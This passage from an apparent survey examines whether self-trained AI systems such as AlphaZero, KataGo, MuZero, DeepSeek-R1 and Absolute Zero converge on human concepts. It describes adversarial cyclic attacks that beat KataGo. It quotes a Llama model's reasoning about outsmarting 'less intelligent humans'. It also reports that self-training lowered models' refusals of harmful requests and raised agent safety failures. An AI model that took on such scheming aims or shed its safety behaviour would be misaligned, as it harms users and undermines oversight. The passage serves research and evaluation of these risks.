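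Othello-GPT had lost no information about the colour of the discs, because a disc's owner and the player to move together determine its colour. Someone who had stopped after the first weighted sums might still have reported that the network lacked the distinction between black and white that every human player makes. Many human players may also think in terms of "mine" and "theirs". Who owns each disc matters to every prediction the network makes, so the result is less informative about facts that a task can ignore, such as the condition of the flowers.

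### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in a network that had learned chess entirely by self-play. Their team included former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. They took many of the concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose evaluation function contains formulas for ideas such as king safety and mobility. They also programmed 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

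For each concept, they trained separate probes on every layer and at many stages of training, typically with 100,000 positions from human games. Many concepts were hard to read from the raw input or the untrained network, and often stayed hard to read until around 32,000 training steps, after which the probes improved rapidly. Within the trained network, the probes usually improved from layer to layer up to about the tenth of 20 layers and then levelled off. Because a layer cannot add information about a position that the input lacked, the improvement across layers means that the network had made the concept easier to read.

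This is strong evidence that a self-taught system can arrive at concepts people recognise. Most earlier examples came from networks trained on human text or on photographs that people had labelled, whereas AlphaZero had seen no human games. However, any strong chess player has reason to notice an undefended queen, so the result supports convergence on concepts that help to win, the kind the natural abstraction hypothesis would predict.

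As AlphaZero became stronger, the probe for Stockfish's measure of threats became more accurate at first and then less accurate. In the later layers, the probe for Stockfish's measure of material, the value of the pieces each side has, declined similarly. AlphaZero may have replaced these concepts with better ones, or stored them in a form that is harder to recover with a weighted sum. The probe scores alone are not enough to tell which.

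McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's total score was furthest from the actual score. In all 12 of those where the estimate was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. AlphaZero's network seems to have taken the coming capture into account, which Stockfish's formula did not. The network may therefore have been right about these positions even though the probe was wrong about Stockfish's score.

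AlphaZero's play also developed differently from human play over the history of chess. Early in training, it tried different openings from those people had first favoured, and it played a greater variety of moves. The probes were trained on human games, so they show how AlphaZero represents positions that people reach, which may differ from those it reaches when playing itself.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues reported less reassuring results in a later study, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They probed a chess network with 270 million parameters for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts. Their best probes were right about 80–85% of the time in the early layers, but accuracy typically fell to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. They conclude that the representations that win games diverge from those that match human thinking.

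This network's developers trained it on positions from human games, with Stockfish's evaluations as the target, so it was not self-taught. If its later layers are less human, a lack of human games cannot be the reason. Late layers have to turn a representation of the position into a prediction about a move, so they may discard concepts that earlier layers have already used.

The probes may also have had too little data, with 1,500 labelled positions from ordinary chess and only 240 from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. Accuracy fell when probes trained on ordinary chess were tested on Chess960. Lomasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had memorised patterns, but the probes could also have learned something specific to ordinary positions. Their most flexible probe did worse than the simpler ones, as one would expect if it had too few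 training examples.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Ordinary probes can find only concepts that somebody has already labelled. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people did not have. A journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), explains the method.

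AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. The team compared the continuation it preferred with one it considered worse, and looked for a direction v in the network's activations that separated the two. If z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along the worse one, the method finds the v with the smallest total weight for which

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

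The direction then scores the preferred line at least as high as the other throughout. The inequality reverses for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. The method uses no human labels.

Many such directions would be useless or already familiar to people, so the team applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that could be taught to another AI system, meaning that studying examples of a concept helped that system find the right moves in similar positions. The second compared AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters and kept only concepts with information specific to AlphaZero's games. In two of the late layers, positions from AlphaZero's games varied in more independent directions than positions from human games. This was not true of the raw board positions, so the difference probably did not come from AlphaZero reaching more varied boards.

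In one example, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn or piece with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage.

Four of the world's top grandmasters, including current and former world champions, then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the new concepts. They studied AlphaZero's choices and tried again with new positions. All four improved, and their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated the plans.

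The improvement of all four grandmasters is weak statistical evidence because the sample is so small. If each had been equally likely to do better or worse the second time, there would have been a 1 in 16 chance of all four improving. Because the same people were tested before and after teaching, it is also hard to tell whether they learned a concept or benefited from general practice with this type of puzzle. The score measures agreement with AlphaZero, although agreeing with a much stronger player usually means playing better.

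The finding shows how a difference from human thinking can be an advantage, and suggests that some of the difference is easy to bridge. Schut and colleagues report that the new concepts often combine familiar ones in ways that break traditional principles. They suggest that people develop fixed expectations about which ideas apply in which positions, while AlphaZero is more flexible. Their method can miss concepts that do not correspond to a single direction, and it filters out those that are hardest to teach. AlphaZero might therefore also have concepts that are much more foreign to people.

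### MuZero's model away from its usual behaviour

Probes test whether a network contains a particular variable. Researchers can also compare a world model's predictions with what really happens. The theory of value equivalence suggests that MuZero's model will have gaps. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how well the model predicts rewards under different behaviour.

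They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft, and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. None learned from human play. The error for a sequence of actions is the difference between the total discounted reward the model predicts and the total the real environment gives. For example, if the discount factor γ is 0.9 and three actions each earn a reward of 1, the true total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If the model misses the last reward, it predicts 1.9, and the error is 0.81.

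The errors were close to zero for short sequences of the agent's usual behaviour, but they grew as the models predicted further ahead, even within the 5 to 10 steps they were trained on. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that gathered their data.

He and colleagues then tested every possible sequence of eight actions for the pole and four actions for the other two games, 256 sequences in each case. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. This held in all three environments and seemed to become clearer with more training. Models from early in training were also poor at predicting how well the agent's later policies would do, except in Breakout, where the test covered only the next five steps.

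These errors limit what the agent can discover by planning. MuZero normally searches its model with the help of a policy network that suggests promising actions. When He and colleagues removed these suggestions and the network that estimates the value of positions at the end of each search, the agent could still plan with the true model of the environment. But with the learned model, it did much worse in the pole task and failed completely in the other two. The suggestions therefore also keep the search in areas where the model is accurate.

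This makes such an agent harder to correct later. Suppose people ask a delivery robot to consider gentler routes than the ones it has always taken. Its model would be least reliable for those routes, even when it only has to predict how many parcels arrive on time, so the robot might reject a gentle route that would work well.

The researchers used simple environments without randomness and measured only reward. They did not check whether the models contained anything that people care about apart from the score. They suggest that models that also learn to reconstruct observations might generalise better.

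### The cyclic attack on KataGo

Go should be a favourable case for self-play because the guarantee for two-player zero-sum games applies to it, although training never fully converges in a game this large. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) searched for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero.

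Researchers trained an adversary to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary started with a random network and played successively stronger versions of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary first lures KataGo into forming a large ring-shaped group around some of the adversary's stones. It then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and this estimate often doesn't fall until one move before the capture.

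The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 search visits per move (a measure of how many possible continuations the program examines). That is much more search than KataGo needs to beat the best human players. With ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on powerful home computers, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The adversary wins by exploiting a specific gap, and is otherwise a poor Go player that loses to amateurs.

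People can exploit the gap too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. He and others beat other leading programs with the same attack.

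Wang and colleagues looked inside KataGo's network for the cause. They compared a position containing a ring with one in which changing a single stone broke the ring. The activations were fairly similar in layer 25, but a few groups of activations in layer 26 differed strongly. Later training against the attack changed those same groups. Some part of the network therefore reacts to the ring, but this does not mean that the network has a general concept of a ring or represents the fact that one can be captured.

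### Attempts to repair the fault

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped working, but after further training it won 47% of games against a KataGo network from May 2023.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested KataGo's improved defence and two others. For the second defence, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they used a different type of network. The table shows how often cyclic attacks succeeded against each version.

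| Version under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the adversaries differed in training time and starting attack. But every version remained vulnerable to an attack developed specifically against it.

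After nine rounds, the final defended version of KataGo lost only a low single-digit percentage of games against the adversaries it had trained with. It also resisted some new adversaries when it had enough time to search. One of these, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train KataGo, won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096. The adversary in the table had trained for longer and remained effective even when KataGo searched far more.

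The successful attacks differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. People find these differences minor and defend against all the variants about equally well. Learning to handle one variant apparently did little to help KataGo with the next.

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that uses no ring. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones in a sequence where it would capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids that capture. The adversary won 91% of games this way against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. KataGo had trained with the rule, and its input marks the moves that the rule makes illegal. As with the tomatoes in Overcooked, the system received the relevant information but did not use it well.

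### Would human games have prevented it?

The gap might exist because KataGo learned without human games. Amateurs quickly learn to recognise the danger, so a program trained on human games might have learned to recognise it too.

Human game records may be a poor source for this lesson, though. Many enthusiasts and professionals played against KataGo or used it to analyse games after it appeared in 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited the weakness before they did. Large rings about to be captured are probably rare in human games as well. People seem to defend successfully because they can apply the ordinary rules of capture to an unusual shape, and a network would not necessarily learn to do that by copying their moves.

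A little direct evidence comes from two projects, cited by Tseng and colleagues, that trained transformer-based Go networks on existing games played by other programs and by people. One of these networks, a hybrid design, judged a set of ring positions better than a conventional network of similar size, but it was still vulnerable. This comparison does not isolate the effect of human games, because the networks also differed in design and many of the games came from programs. A proper test would be to train two otherwise identical systems, one with human games and one without, and then develop a new attack against each.

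The network's architecture is another possible cause. KataGo's developer suggested that its convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, had learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method failed on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore used only self-play games to train a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top human players but lost 78% of games to an adapted cyclic attack. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. The fault can therefore occur without convolution, although a much deeper transformer or some other design might still avoid it.

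Limited coverage of the game in training explains more of the evidence. An agent that plays copies of itself never meets an opponent who deliberately builds rings, so it rarely loses by misjudging them. Each defence worked well against the attacks it had covered, which fits this explanation. But limited coverage can't be the full explanation, because thousands of games with rings did not teach KataGo to handle slightly different rings. A person needs far fewer examples, so the way these networks generalise must also contribute.

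If coverage is the main problem, training against more varied opponents should help, and those opponents need not be human. Tseng and colleagues suggest training with populations of different strategies, or with methods designed to approach an equilibrium. But people did contribute to KataGo's partial repair. Its developer wrote the first training positions by hand and added others after online players found new forms of the attack.

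Unlike the flower bed, the ring poses a danger that the reward fully covers, because a Go player who loses a large group usually loses the game. Self-play left the gap because no opponent made the reward depend on it, and a single opponent who did was enough to expose it. No opponent could expose a missing human value this way, because the agent would not lose any games by ignoring it.

### Do networks converge as they improve?

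Each of these studies examines one kind of system. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the much broader proposal that as networks become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The idea resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it concerns something researchers can measure, the similarity between whole representations.

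In one test, Huh and colleagues ran pictures through a vision network and the matching captions through a language model. For each picture, they found the ten others with the most similar representations in the vision network, and they did the same for the captions in the language model. A picture and its caption scored 0.3 if three of their ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. Better language models tended to agree more closely with the vision networks. However, the highest average score was only about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this indicates weak similarity or strong similarity obscured by noise.

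The apparent convergence between networks may be partly an artefact. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that common measures of similarity rise with network size even when there is no real relationship. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores obtained after randomly shuffling which items belong together. Much of the convergence then disappeared for measures of overall structure, but the networks still matched on which items are close neighbours. Two networks may therefore both place a cat closer to a dog than to a bus, but arrange animals and vehicles differently as a whole.

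Good performance also does not guarantee a well-organised representation. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks that produce the same picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose which of several evolving pictures to develop further. Others learned to reproduce the finished picture through conventional training. The Picbreeder networks often represented meaningful parts of the picture separately, while the conventional ones mixed them together. People's choices may have helped, but the two kinds of network also developed through completely different processes, so the comparison does not show that human involvement made the difference.

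Even where networks and people group objects similarly, they may do so for different reasons. A person might separate bananas from hammers because bananas are food, and a network might do so because they are yellow. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) used millions of human judgements about which of three objects was the odd one out. They derived corresponding choices from an image network's activations, then found a small set of dimensions that explained each set of choices. People relied mainly on semantic dimensions, such as whether something is an animal or food, while the network relied more on visual ones, such as shape, colour and texture.

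None of these comparisons involved a self-taught system like AlphaZero. The language models had learned from human writing, and the vision networks from photographs that people chose to take, in many cases with human captions or labels. The network in the odd-one-out study had learned to assign photographs to categories that people had defined. Convergence among such systems could therefore partly reflect their shared human sources. A complete lack of human data also cannot explain the preference for visual dimensions. A category label shows which photographs belong together but not why, so the network can use whatever visual differences separate the categories. Human judgements of similarity contain more of the missing information, and some researchers have retrained networks on them.

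## Training runs in which language models learn from their own outputs

Unlike AlphaZero, language models start from human text, so they have human habits that they could lose in later training. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for one of the best-documented experiments, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages and e-books. From such text, a model learns how people write and argue, and a good deal about what they value. This section examines whether a model loses any of this when it trains further on its own outputs.

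### Rewards for correct answers

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes how it trained a model to reason. The first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned without any human examples of reasoning. It received problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and wrote 16 answers to each, with its reasoning before the final result. A program then checked the results, for example by comparing them with a known solution or by running the code. Training made each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

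advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. (This leaves out a second reward, for placing the reasoning between the right markers.) The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58. These values don't depend on how the reasoning reads, so a correct answer that switches between English and Chinese gets the same advantage as one in clear English.

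With this method, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the human average. The model also checked its own work more often, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek argues that human solutions often leave out this checking, so a model that imitates them may learn to reason less well. But the habit probably came from people originally. The base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek itself concludes that pretrained models already have much of the potential that reinforcement learning brings out.

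R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and occasionally mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek suggests the mixing occurred because the base model had learned mostly from those two languages. R1-Zero may still have been able to keep to one language, but nothing in its reward favoured doing so. The training did include a small penalty for moving away from a reference model, which could have served as an anchor policy. But DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the anchor drifted along with the model over 10,400 steps.

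Researchers had already seen a stronger form of this drift in much smaller systems. In 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained agents on human negotiations about how to divide a set of objects, then let the agents bargain with each other for points. When both agents kept learning, their messages moved away from human language, so the team kept one of them fixed. Similar drift occurs in reference games, where a speaker describes a picture and a listener has to pick it out from several. Language is a convention, so two agents that change their use of words in the same way can keep scoring well even when people can no longer understand them. R1-Zero had no listener, since the checking program did not evaluate its reasoning. But the model still had to use that reasoning to reach the right answer, which probably limited how far it could drift.

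### The remedy in R1 and its cost

For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company first trained the base model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) explains that some of these were R1-Zero outputs that human annotators had corrected. The next round of reinforcement learning added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language.

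DeepSeek then had the resulting model answer a large set of problems several times each. It kept only correct answers whose reasoning didn't mix languages or contain long paragraphs or blocks of code. About 600,000 examples remained, and DeepSeek used them for supervised training together with about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks. Most of the examples were still the model's own data, but people had decided which to keep. A last round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

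The table shows scores at each stage. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about format. In ArenaHard, another language model judges its answers to open-ended questions. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad, and GPQA consists of doctoral-level science questions.

| Stage | IF-Eval | ArenaHard | AIME | CNMO | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 46.6 | 53.6 | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 |
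| Readable examples | 71.7 | 77.0 | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with language reward | 72.0 | 73.2 | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 |
| Supervised training on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 75.6 | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 |
| Final R1 | 83.3 | 92.3 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 |

The readable examples made the model much better at following instructions but considerably worse at mathematics. DeepSeek attributes the decline to the small number of examples. Later stages recovered the loss on AIME, but the final model still scored below R1-Zero on CNMO and GPQA. The stages differ in too many ways to tell how much of that gap comes from making the output readable.

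DeepSeek tested the effect of the language reward separately on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, language consistency stayed stable, mathematics scores were about the same and programming scores were slightly lower. In this case, a simple human-centred reward preserved a human convention with little loss in performance, although the designers had to notice the problem first. Even with this reward, R1 may still reason and reply in English when someone writes in a language other than English or Chinese.

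The helpfulness reward was less reliable. It came from a model trained on 66,000 pairs of answers, and DeepSeek-V3, rather than people, had picked the better answer in each pair. Even a reward meant to represent human preferences can be a proxy objective. When training relied on this one for too long, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps.

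### Problems that the model sets itself

People chose the problems that R1-Zero practised on. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed this human contribution too by having one language model write and solve the problems.

Every problem involves a short computer program, an input and the resulting output. As the proposer, the model usually writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. The problem is valid if the program runs without errors, uses no software packages from a list of potentially harmful ones, and gives the same output when run again. The same model then acts as the solver, and has to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples and a short description.

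The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, with penalties for wrong or badly formatted ones. The proposer's reward depends on r, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

proposer's reward = 1 − r if r is between 0 and 1, and 0 if r is exactly 0 or 1

The proposer earns a reward of 0.75 for a problem that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts, and 0.25 for one it gets right in six. The proposer earns nothing for problems that the solver always or never solves. As the solver improves, the proposer has to find harder problems to keep earning reward.

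Zhao and colleagues started the system with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Self-play then raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on standard tests of coding and mathematics from 40.2 to 50.4. This was 1.8 points above the best comparable model, even though such models had trained on thousands of problems chosen by people. The mathematics score alone rose by 15.2 points, although the training included no mathematics problems. The result strongly supports the view that self-generated practice can replace human examples in areas where a program can check the answers. Self-play helped Meta's Llama-3.1-8B less, raising its average from 16.0 to 19.2, while a method that used human-curated problems raised it to 20.5.

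The Llama run also produced alarming reasoning. In one output, the model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment". They mention several such instances and recommend further study and human oversight.

A single line like this cannot show that self-play changed the model's goals. Llama was trained on human writing, which includes many stories about scheming machines, so it may have produced similar lines before self-play. The proposer's instructions might also have encouraged a competitive tone. The reward depends on the answer, so a strange remark along the way need not lower it.

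Researchers could test the anecdote by collecting 10,000 pieces of reasoning from before training and 10,000 from after, and asking graders who don't know which are which to count the alarming ones. An increase from 3 to 30, repeated over several training runs, would suggest that training had an effect. Researchers could then train a second model for just as long on problems written by people, to see whether the self-generated problems were responsible. They would also need to test whether the model behaves differently, because an odd sentence in the middle of a programming exercise may have no consequences.

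### Refusals before and after self-training

*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) tracked how often three models, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, refused harmful requests during 500 steps of self-training. At the start, all three refused 96–99% of the time. The rate fell by about 15 to 20 percentage points in the first 200 steps and ended at around 70–75%. The pattern was similar for both self-training methods, Absolute Zero and EVOL-RL.

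This is much better evidence of narrowing than the remark from the Llama run, because it compares the same models before and after training. A plausible cause is that, in self-play on programming problems, a solver never earns a reward when it declines to answer, so training may favour attempting every request. If so, the reward discourages refusals, whereas a delivery robot's reward simply doesn't account for flowers.

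*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* concludes that declining safety is an inherent risk of unconstrained self-training. The decline appeared in three model families, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one design. But a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of self-generated data from that of further training in general.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that self-play with the original Absolute Zero method, which uses reinforcement learning, damaged safety less than a version that used supervised fine-tuning instead. The model behaved safely in 63.5% of tests with reinforcement learning and 52.25% with supervised fine-tuning. The paper also cites earlier studies in which models became less safe after fine-tuning on harmless data. It suggests that the safety training of current models is shallow and that training for almost any other task can overwrite it.

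The decisive test would be to train two copies of a model for the same number of steps with the same reward, one on problems it wrote itself and the other on problems written by people. If refusals fell equally in both, the cause would be a reward that covers only correct answers, and using human-written problems would not prevent the decline.

Agents can also change through what they store from experience. *SEABench* (2026) compared self-evolving agents with versions that had not evolved, using three base models and three parts of the agent that could change. The self-evolving agents had 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts (32.2%), and the unevolved agents had 833 in the same number (24.3%), so many of the failures would have occurred without self-evolution. The benchmark puts agents under pressure to satisfy users and complete tasks, so neither rate is an estimate of how often agents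 fail in ordinary use.

An agent can become less safe without forgetting what it learned from human text. The agents in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) keep the same language model and learn only by adding to an external memory. If attacks on such an agent succeed more often after it has gained experience, the memory must be responsible, and clearing it would restore the original agent. Retraining can be reversed this easily only if somebody has kept the earlier model.

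### Repeated training on generated text

R1-Zero and Absolute Zero check answers before learning from them. Without such a check, a model learns from whatever the previous model wrote. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) examines what happens when this is repeated over many generations. It calls the result model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases, the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, its outputs barely resemble the original data and often vary much less.

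A model trained on its own outputs can lose a rare convention through sampling alone. Suppose 1% of texts contain a certain dialect word, and each generation of the model learns the exact frequencies in 100 texts, then writes 100 new ones to train the next. The chance that none of the first generation's texts contains the word is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, later generations cannot recover the word, because it is absent from their training texts.

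| Generations | Chance that the word has disappeared |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 5 | about 73% |
| 10 | about 84% |

Suppose each model learns from 100 texts written by the model before it. If 20 words each started in one of those texts, about three of the words would remain after ten generations. Shumailov and colleagues prove that in this kind of process a case with initial probability q eventually disappears with probability 1 − q, which is 99% for each of these words. In the remaining 1% of runs, the word ends up in every text. Larger samples delay the loss but do not prevent it. With 10,000 texts per generation, a word that starts in 1% of them would last a long time, but a word that starts in only one of them would be in almost the same position as the 20 words above.

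The word's average frequency across many such runs stays at 1% because the word becomes more common in the few runs where it survives. The average can look stable while nearly every run loses the word, so *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that researchers should judge collapse by the probability that a single sequence of training runs goes wrong. Developers of large models can afford only one such sequence.

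Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. When each later generation trained only on the previous one's output, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the original model wrote about architecture, but the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

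The models in this experiment generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so unusual wording probably disappeared faster than it would have with random sampling. The later models also wrote some text that the original would almost never have produced, which means collapse involves new errors as well as lost variety.

### When real data stays in the mix

In a second version of the experiment, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance declined only slightly. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept all the real data, added each generation's output to it, and found that collapse no longer occurred.

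The example of the dialect word helps explain why. Suppose the first 100 texts are real and stay in the pool, and each generation adds 100 more. When added, the second batch makes up half of the pool, the third batch makes up a third, and so on. A chance error in the nth batch therefore changes the word's overall share by only 1/n of that error, and adds only 1/n² as much variance as the original 100 texts did. The sum 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on stays below 0.65, so all the later generations together add less variance than the original sample. When new texts replace the old ones, each generation initially adds about as much variance as the original sample did.

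*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) found that, in a simple linear model, generated data that differs systematically from real data adds an error that persists unless the generated share shrinks towards zero. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite finding of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who studied whether errors keep growing from one generation to the next, while *Strong Model Collapse* examines whether they ever fall to the level that real data alone would allow. Errors could stop growing and still remain permanently above that level.

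Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, argue that much of the debate comes from such differences in definition. They point out that an early version of the work by Shumailov and colleagues defines collapse as lost tails and merged categories, but then proves a result about average error growing without limit. The definition matters for narrowing because average error hardly changes when a model loses something that occurs in 1% of texts, so a stable average does not guarantee that rare expressions or minority views survive. The calculation with the growing pool is more reassuring on this point, provided that the rare case was in the real data to begin with.

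Generated data can also be harmless when a model trains on nothing else. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers networks of models that train on one another's outputs. In its analysis, a model collapses if there is a path to it from a model that lacks stable sources. One model in its example trains only on text from another model and does not collapse, because the other model learns only from stable sources.

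Keeping human-written text in the training data requires identifying it. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) studies the more realistic case in which nobody has labelled the human and generated texts, and uses a detector to separate them. The difficulty arises in practice. DeepSeek did not deliberately add generated text to the training data for DeepSeek-V3-Base, but found that some of the web pages in it contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

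### Loss of range in language

*Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language* (2026) found that when models were trained repeatedly on their own outputs, superficial markers of style became more common while deeper syntactic structures disappeared. A count of different words might miss the loss of these structures. Recursive fine-tuning can also strengthen existing biases, according to earlier work cited in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025).

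*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites studies in which larger models and larger datasets made collapse worse. The paper instead proposes using a variety of models to reduce it. This resembles training with varied partners in Overcooked, and it probably has the same weakness. Different models can preserve different rare expressions, but they cannot restore one that all of them have lost.

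Human-centred training can also narrow a model's language. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) describes one set of tests in which instruction tuning, where models learn from examples how to respond to requests, increased the variety of words but reduced the variety of sentence structures and meanings. Researchers therefore need to measure how much range a model had already lost while being trained as a helpful assistant before they attribute a loss to self-training.

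## Observations of deployed systems that shape their own data

A language model that trains on its own outputs produces its own training data directly. Systems in everyday use can also shape their data indirectly, because their decisions determine which outcomes get recorded. A lender learns who repays only from the loans it makes, police find crimes where they patrol, and a video app learns whether people like a clip only by showing it to them. If a system then trains on these records, its earlier decisions influence its later ones.

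A company can accidentally distort the data its own system relies on. Google Flu Trends estimated flu cases from people's searches. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, report that its estimates were consistently too high from 2011 to 2014, and that many people blame a change to Google's search suggestions. Google had started suggesting flu-related searches to people who did not have flu, and Flu Trends counted those searches as signs of illness.

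### Outcomes that nobody records

Researchers call the lender's difficulty the selective-labels problem, following work by Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017. A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, and here the lender's choices determine who has one. Courts face the same problem with bail, since they find out whether a defendant will return for trial only if they release them.

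Selective labels perpetuate a bank's mistaken distrust of some applicants and also hide the mistake from anyone who checks the model. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. The model accepts 600, of whom 570 repay, and refuses 400, of whom 300 would have repaid. The bank's records show that the model was right about 95% of the people it accepted, but it was right about only 670 of the 1,000 applicants, or 67%. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research that found this kind of distortion in lending, where tests on approved applicants misrepresented both the accuracy and the fairness of algorithms for all applicants.

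Lenders often use "reject inference", which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes as estimating the missing outcomes, for example by extrapolating from accepted applicants. Extrapolation works only as far as the refused applicants resemble the accepted ones. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail here, even if no hidden factor influenced the decisions. One such correction gives extra weight to accepted applicants who look like refused ones, but if the bank has refused everyone from a certain district, there are no accepted applicants from that district to weight.

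*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops the idea that disagreement between decision-makers can supply some of the missing outcomes. Suppose a bank assigns each applicant at random to one of two loan officers. For every 100 applicants each officer sees, the strict one accepts 50, of whom 2 default, and the lenient one accepts 70, of whom 5 default. If the lenient officer accepts everyone the strict one would, the additional 20 people account for about 3 defaults, a rate of 15%. The bank now has an estimate for some of the people the strict officer turns away, but it still knows nothing about the 30 whom both would refuse.

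### Patrols that follow the records

Predictive policing software estimates where crime will occur to help police decide where to patrol. PredPol, one of the best-known programs, uses only the type, place and time of recorded crimes. Each crime temporarily raises the predicted rate for its area, much as an earthquake raises the expected rate of aftershocks nearby.
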